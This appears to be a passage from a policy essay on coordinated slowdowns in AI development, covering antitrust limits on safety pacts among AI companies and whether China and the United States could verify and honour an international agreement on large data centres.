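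Two cases against carmakers show why regulators distrust agreements to go slowly. In 1969 the American government accused the country's leading manufacturers of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce smog, and they settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. AI companies could likewise use a safety pact to avoid competing on safety.

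The law still allows a company to slow down on its own, even if it hopes others will follow. Companies can usually share information about dangerous failures and develop common tests, as long as they do not use them to fix prices or shut out rivals. They may also lobby Congress together for a law that slows all of them down, and obeying such a law would not be collusion.

Informal encouragement from officials would not protect a private deal. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court held that price-fixing was not made legal because the government knew about it and acquiesced. The safety meetings under the White House accord are probably lawful, but an agreement at one of them to delay the next models might not be. The assurance contract described above, in which six developers slow down once five have signed, would be safest with an explicit exemption from Congress. A narrow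 exemption could cover specified safety measures and require a regulator to attend the talks, so that companies could not use them to divide up the market.

### Would China comply?

The most common objection to an international agreement is that China would cheat and nobody would find out. Arms control offers evidence for and against this worry. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after joining it. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's bases, and the two sides had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles by 1991. That treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of building a forbidden missile.

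A limit on the largest data centres would be easier to verify than a ban on research into better algorithms, much as a missile treaty is easier to verify than a ban on biological weapons. Inspectors can count missiles, but biological research for weapons can look much like research for medicine. An agreement is therefore easiest to verify while dangerous systems still need enormous data centres. Waiting for better verification methods is risky, because more efficient training could make dangerous projects smaller in the meantime.

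Another objection is that China would never want such an agreement. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes ambitious joint action very difficult. Xi said at the September summit that AI should always remain under human control, but that statement was easy to make, as were those of the companies.

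The same doubt applies to the United States. Its president has said that whoever wins AI wins, and Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that American companies had to keep their lead. A Chinese official would have good reason to ask whether Washington would honour a pause that erased that lead. Katzke and Futerman regard political will as a bigger obstacle than verification, and the record of 2026 supports them, since neither government has proposed a limit that the other could check.

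Amodei replies that the United States can make its companies safer without China's cooperation if it also protects its lead. Mowshowitz agrees, and thinks the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. That depends on how much delay the precautions cause. Anthropic recently postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment. A two-month delay would use up more than half of a three-month lead. American rules could therefore allow for better testing and short delays, but not much more unless export controls slowed China by about as much.

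The two governments could begin with steps that neither would regret if the other cheated. Each could declare its largest data centres and let the other check the list against satellite images before either accepted any limit on their use. If one declaration were false, the other side would find out while it was still free to race. Several accurate declarations would give both sides some evidence for estimating p.
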